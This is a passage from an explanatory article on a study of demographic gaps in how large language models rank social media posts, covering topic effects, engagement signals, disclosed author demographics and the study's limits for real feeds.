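Differences in topic account for part of the age gap. News and social issues made up 15.3 percent of posts by 18-to-24-year-olds and 48.7 percent of posts by people aged 65 and over. When the prompt only asked the models to rank the posts, about 60 percent of the posts they picked were on this topic, compared with 35 percent of the pool. If only topic affected the choice, the oldest authors would get about 15 percent more exposure than under a random draw, and the youngest about 21 percent less.

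The evidence that content explains the gap is weaker for race. After the researchers adjusted for topic, length, tone and other features, the shortfall for Black authors remained statistically significant only with Claude. The gap may have persisted undetected with the other two models, since the sample included only 86 Black authors. Across all groups, the adjustment reduced the significant associations by a median of 33 percent, so something the researchers did not measure, possibly dialect, may account for much of the rest.

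### Telling the model who wrote each post

Likes and retweets affected the rankings more than demographic labels did. Using text alone, the models selected posts by authors who averaged about 57,000 followers, compared with 6,300 for those whose posts they rejected. When the models were also given likes and retweets, the average for selected posts rose to about 116,000. A few very large accounts dominate these averages, but the pattern is consistent with popularity feedback, in which popular accounts gain further exposure. Adding likes and retweets generally widened the demographic gaps, though it reduced the advantage of older authors.

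The researchers then put each author's nine survey answers next to the post, which changed the rankings little. The shortfall for Black authors was 2.1 points with the text alone and 2.4 points with the survey answers included.

The result suggests that hiding demographic labels would do little to equalize exposure, but it does not show that identity has no effect on the models' rankings. The researchers disclosed demographics only when the models also had follower and engagement data, so the effect might be larger with text alone. A model may also respond differently to a label such as "Race: Black" than to a dialect it associates with Black speakers.

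In a separate test, the researchers asked the models to guess authors' demographics from single posts. Claude correctly identified 96 percent of White authors but only 17 percent of Black authors, while the other two models usually refused to guess. Pagan and colleagues point out that a model's rankings could still depend on information that its answers don't reveal.

### How far the results apply to real feeds

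Both experiments used fixed pools of 100 posts, so they don't capture any effect of how a feed chooses its candidates. The researchers also counted only whether a post made the top ten, not its position within the ten.

The models had no information about the viewer either. Personalization could spread exposure more evenly if viewers want different things, but it could also bring viewers' preferences for certain groups back into the ranking. *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed* describes a step in X's code that infers the viewer's gender, which could affect creators' exposure if men and women respond to different authors.

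Using stated demographics removes the April study's biggest weakness, but the YouGov sample is older and more politically centrist than Twitter/X users in general. It includes only 17 Asian authors, so the finding that all three models favored them is weakly supported. The main statistical model groups posts by trial rather than by author, so the results are probably less certain than the significance tests suggest.

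Newer models have replaced all the versions tested and may have different preferences. Neither study tested Grok, and the results don't apply directly to X's main ranker, which predicts engagement. They are more relevant to tools like Attie, which turn a user's request into a feed, and to any platform that uses a model to judge posts. The posts were short texts, so the results are weak evidence of how a model would judge a video from its images and sound.

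These limits make the size of the gaps a poor guide to any live feed. They cast less doubt on the mechanism, since both experiments found strong preferences for certain kinds of content, and the YouGov data show that groups write different amounts of it. Each time a platform changes its model or prompt, it could repeat the YouGov test on posts from its own creators who have agreed to state their demographics. The original test needed only 100 rankings for each combination of model, prompt and information.
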